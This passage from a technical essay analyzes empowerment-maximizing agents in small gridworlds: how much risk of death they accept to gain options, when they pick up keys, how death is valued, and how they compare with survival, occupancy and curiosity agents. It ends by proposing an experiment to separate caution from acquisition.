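(1 − p) × log₂ m > log₂ n, or p < 1 − log₂ n / log₂ m

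For an agent that has 3 options and could have 6, the limit is 1 − 1.58/2.58, or about 39 percent. For an agent that has 1,024 options and could have 2,048, it is 1 − 10/11, or about 9 percent. The table also gives the limits if a designer added a 10-bit penalty for dying.

| Options now | Options if it survives | Highest risk accepted | With a 10-bit penalty for dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Anything short of certain death | 9% |
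| 3 | 6 | 39% | 8% |
| 13 | 26 | 21% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 9% | 5% |

Each doubling of the agent's options adds one bit, but the agent also has more bits to lose, so it grows more cautious as its options increase. An agent with 1,024 options would accept a 39 percent risk of death only if surviving gave it about 81,000 options. An agent with a single option has no bits to lose, so it ranks its present state no higher than death and will try almost anything.

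This pattern comes from the logarithm. An agent that maximized the plain number of options would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double them, however many it had. An agent that judged each gamble by its worst outcome would refuse every gamble unless it had only one option and so nothing to lose.

The risk an agent accepts can also depend on how long the gain lasts. A greedy agent with 3 options would take a 39 percent risk of death to get 6, even if the extra options disappeared one step later. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of its empowerment, with γ at 0.9, would accept only about a 6 percent risk for the same gain, because dying would also eliminate all its later options. If the gain were permanent, both agents would accept 39 percent.

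### A key that the agent would rather leave alone

The two behaviors can conflict even when nothing is dangerous. In the row of six cells described earlier, a key in cell 1 opens a door between cells 3 and 4. Suppose the agent is in cell 1, has a horizon of three steps, and can never put the key down after picking it up. The table shows how many outcomes it can bring about.

| What the sensor covers | Before taking the key | After taking it | Does the agent take it? |
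|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Whether it holds the key | 2 | 1 | No |
| Both | 6 | 4 | No |
| Both, if it can put the key back in cell 1 | 6 | 7 | Yes |

If the sensor registers both the agent's position and whether it holds the key, an agent without the key has six possible outcomes, since it can end up in any of three cells with or without the key. Taking the key lets it reach a fourth cell, but it can't put the key down again, so only four outcomes remain. The agent therefore stands next to the key without taking it, to avoid losing options.

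The agent takes the key if it can put it back. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, the agent could also put the key back, which may be partly why it carried the key to the center of its grid. A different horizon or sensor could also have changed the outcome. The third premise is therefore about particular keys in particular worlds.

### What death is worth

The risk calculation sets the value of death at zero. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) shows how much such a choice can matter, although it varies the value for a different kind of agent. That agent uses active inference, which means it seeks states it prefers and observations that reduce its uncertainty. It lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It could store up to 30 units of energy, used one per step and gained 15 when it found food. It had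 to visit a source to find out whether there was food there.

The researchers tried three penalties for running out of energy. With a penalty of zero, an agent that chose its actions fairly randomly rated being almost dead above being full and behaved self-destructively. With a penalty of 1,382, which matched the preferences they had given the agent, it lived much longer but became rigid and stayed in a small part of the grid. With a penalty of 100, it survived and still explored, so they used that value in their main experiments. An agent that almost always took the best-rated action behaved much the same with all three penalties.

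An active-inference agent minimizes a sum of penalties, so it can prefer death if death carries no penalty. Empowerment is never negative, so being alive is never worth less to an empowerment agent than a death valued at zero. This makes zero a less arbitrary value for death in an empowerment agent than in an active-inference agent. However, learned estimates of empowerment can be negative, as some of Song and colleagues' estimates for language models were. If an agent's estimates stayed negative and death ended the episode, the agent would gain by dying.

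A similar question arises for the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents try to make their future actions and states as varied as possible. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) suggests that these agents seem to pursue goals because the need to keep their long-term paths varied limits how much they pursue immediate variety. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, Kiefer also argues that this principle and active inference differ mainly in whether the requirement to stay alive is explicit or implicit.

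One could describe empowerment-maximizing agents as having a drive for options plus a hidden rule against dying. That rule depends on how the designer programs death, so the single drive makes agents cautious about death only in worlds where death ends their control.

### Agents rewarded only for surviving

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues trained an agent rewarded only for survival, and it did not learn the complex crafting that their empowerment agents learned. This suggests that acquisition was not just a means of staying alive for the empowerment agents. The evidence is thin, because the researchers describe the result in one sentence without numbers, and their inventory sensor already favored gathering materials.

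Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made similar but more detailed comparisons, using agents that followed the maximum occupancy principle. In several tests, they gave the survival agents just enough random behavior to live as long, on average, as the occupancy agents.

In one test, the agent was a mouse in a grid with a cat, a home that the cat could not enter and a single source of food. The occupancy mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. The survival mouse stayed closer to the food and went clockwise about 90 percent of the time.

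Two physical tasks gave similar results. The survival agent kept a pole hinged on a cart nearly upright, as far as possible from the angles that would end the run. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side. In a simulated four-legged body, the survival agent spent long periods in one place, while the occupancy agent walked, jumped and spun.

These tests show that caution does not require a wide range of behavior. They don't include objects such as keys or tools, so they provide less evidence about acquisition. In the balancing test, an observer could easily mistake one motive for another, because an empowerment agent and a survival agent both hold the pole upright, the first because it has the most control there and the second because it is safest there.

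### Counting possible paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed *causal entropic forces* in 2013 as another way to get purposeful behavior from a preference for open futures. According to *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), the force pushes a system toward nearby states with more possible future paths, all of which are assumed to be equally likely. A range of simulated systems behaved in apparently intelligent ways under this force. In one, described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a cart moved to keep a pole upright.

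Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the theory as stated could not explain these results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If random disturbances are the same everywhere, so is this sum, and the force is zero. Suppose a coin toss moves a particle left or right every second. Ten tosses add ten bits of uncertainty wherever the particle starts, so no force pushes it toward any particular place. Kappen added that the continuous-time version was incomplete because it needed a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called their claim about maximizing the diversity of future paths "only partially true."

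Kappen's objection does not apply to empowerment. In the coin-toss example, the particle cannot influence where it goes, so its empowerment is zero. On a pendulum with equal noise everywhere, the agent's pushes still have larger effects near the top, so empowerment can rank the upright position above the hanging one where path entropy cannot.

### Agents that use their options

The maximum occupancy principle also counts paths, but it includes the agent's own choices. The agent picks the policy that maximizes the expected value of

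Σ γᵗ × [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy, weighted by α, measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second, weighted by β, measures how unpredictable their results are. Unpredictable results lower a state's empowerment. Under this principle, they don't affect the state's value if β is zero, and they raise it if β is positive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would approximate empowerment.

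Death leaves the occupancy agent with only one action, so it can add no more entropy. It therefore avoids dying and seeks food, which lets it keep moving. In the world with four rooms, the occupancy agent stored energy and then visited every room, while the empowerment agent shuttled between the food and the middle of a room. Both agents stayed alive, but the occupancy agent has to use its options to earn reward, while the empowerment agent only needs to have them available.

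In the cat-and-mouse test, the cat was a danger on the way to food. The occupancy mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked getting caught to reach the food when it was close to starving. This resembles the risk table, in which an agent with less to lose accepts more danger. But the starving mouse also risked death by staying away from the food. A better test of whether an agent would risk its life for a gain would be to place a danger between a well-fed agent and a key to new rooms.

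In 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared all three kinds of agent on their grid with two food sources. The empowerment agent found one source and stayed near it, much like the active-inference agent. The occupancy agent moved between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and spent 26 percent of its time standing on food, compared with 3.8 times and 41 percent for an active-inference agent with a comparable lifespan.

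The comparison put the empowerment agent at a disadvantage because it looked only five steps ahead, while the other two agents looked about 100. The food sources were eight steps apart, so from one source it could not detect the benefit of going to the other. Doubling its horizon to ten steps would have raised the number of action sequences for each state from 3,125 to about 9.8 million, and the researchers decided against it because of the computation required.

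It is also unclear why the empowerment agent stayed near the food. Its sensor included its energy level, so being near food let it choose between a high and a low reading as well as avoid starvation. This could be caution, acquisition or both. Removing energy from the sensor while still letting the agent starve would help separate the two motives.

### Curiosity and keys

Curiosity could also lead an agent to pick up a key, because a key makes new observations possible. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) compared a curious agent with one whose reward was inspired by empowerment. Two networks predicted the second agent's next observation, but only one received the agent's action as input. The agent's reward was how much more accurate that network's predictions were than the other's. The curious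 agent received more reward for observations that were harder to compress, which were usually unfamiliar.

Both agents, and a third without an intrinsic reward, also received one point for completing a task. Massari and colleagues trained each agent ten times in each of three gridworlds and recorded how many steps it needed to reach a perfect average score.

| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity | Empowerment-inspired |
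|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms with unlocked doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Find a key behind one door, then unlock another | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

Curiosity worked best in the first task and the empowerment-inspired reward in the third. In the second, the differences were not statistically significant. One training run went badly for all three agents, and with that run excluded, the curious agent was faster than the other two. The empowerment-inspired agent still did no better than the one without an intrinsic reward.

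The mixed results with keys are weak evidence against empowerment as a reason to take them. The reward was based on only one step ahead, so it could not account for rooms that a key would open several steps later. The results also do not show why any agent took a key, because two of the tasks required taking one. None of the tasks contained a deadly trap, so the experiment did not test whether curious agents are less cautious.

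### Trading options against a task

An agent with a task may have to give up options to complete it. Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define a measure that includes both:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), subject to the average of Q(s, A) being at least Q̄

Q is the total reward the agent can expect after a sequence of actions, and Q̄ is the lowest average Q the designer will accept. The measure counts only the control the agent can have while meeting that minimum. To choose actions, the agent adds its empowerment to μ times the expected reward. Its choices depend only on empowerment at μ = 0 and only on expected reward at a very high μ.

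In one grid, the shortest path to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, and the agent lost one point for every step before the goal. With μ at 0.03 and a horizon of four steps, the agent walked to the tunnel entrance and stopped. With μ at 0.04, it stopped one cell inside the tunnel. With μ at 0.17, it went through and reached the goal.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare the agent that stops to a cautious person who avoids confined spaces because it would be hard to react to a surprise there. The agent stopped because going on would have reduced its options, even though the tunnel contained nothing harmful. It might also have stopped if the tunnel had led to a key, so a strong enough reluctance to lose options can prevent an agent from gaining more.

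Another grid had two goals. The route to one crossed cells with an extra half-point penalty, and the route to the other crossed cells where the agent often slipped sideways. With μ at 10.2, the agent took the slippery route, which was better for the task. At 6.7, it took the penalized route and kept its control. In both cases, it first walked up the middle of the grid and put off the choice for as long as it could.

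Keeping options open could help if the task changes. The researchers tested this in 10,000 simulations by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. After the change, an agent that had gone around the tunnel did at least as well as one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. The benefit was small even though the score left out the steps before the change, when the detour may have put the agent at a disadvantage.

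### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could test this more directly with four versions of a small gridworld: one with a deadly trap, one with a key, one with both and one with neither. In the version with both, they could put the trap on the way to the key and vary the chance that the trap kills the agent. They would count deaths and key pickups, and repeat the test with different sensors and horizons. Dead agents should stay in the simulation with no control, so that the end of an episode does not add a separate reason to survive.

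The row of six cells gives exact predictions for such a test. Suppose that picking up the key is itself dangerous, and that a dead agent stays in cell 1. The sensor reads only position, so death looks the same as standing still. A greedy agent in cell 1 should take the key only if the risk is below these limits:

| Horizon | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 21% |
| 5 steps | 23% |
| 6 steps | 7% |

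The three-step limit follows from the earlier calculation, in which empowerment rose from 1.58 to 2.00 bits. At six steps, taking a safe key doesn't increase empowerment, but taking a slightly dangerous one does, because the agent can't be sure of reaching the cells behind the door until it has survived the danger and has the key.

If one drive controls both behaviors, pickups should stop near these limits, and the limits should move with the horizon as calculated. An agent with separate rewards for surviving and collecting might match one of the limits, but there would be no reason to expect it to match all three. Another check is to use a sensor that covers both the position and the key. With that sensor, an agent that can't put the key down should not pick up even a safe one.

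To learn which results are specific to empowerment, researchers could test agents rewarded for survival, curiosity or varied behavior in the same worlds. A survival agent should ignore the key if getting it carries any risk, since the key doesn't help it survive. A curious agent might take the key once for the novelty and then stop seeking it.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Salge and colleagues combined a danger with a useful object in the lava bridge experiment, but they did not vary the risk or remove either the danger or the object. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a cat near the food, but the mouse was not an empowerment-maximizing agent. Massari and colleagues included keys but no traps. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full design. It would take little computation, because with four actions and a horizon of six steps, a computer has to check only 4,096 action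 sequences for each state.
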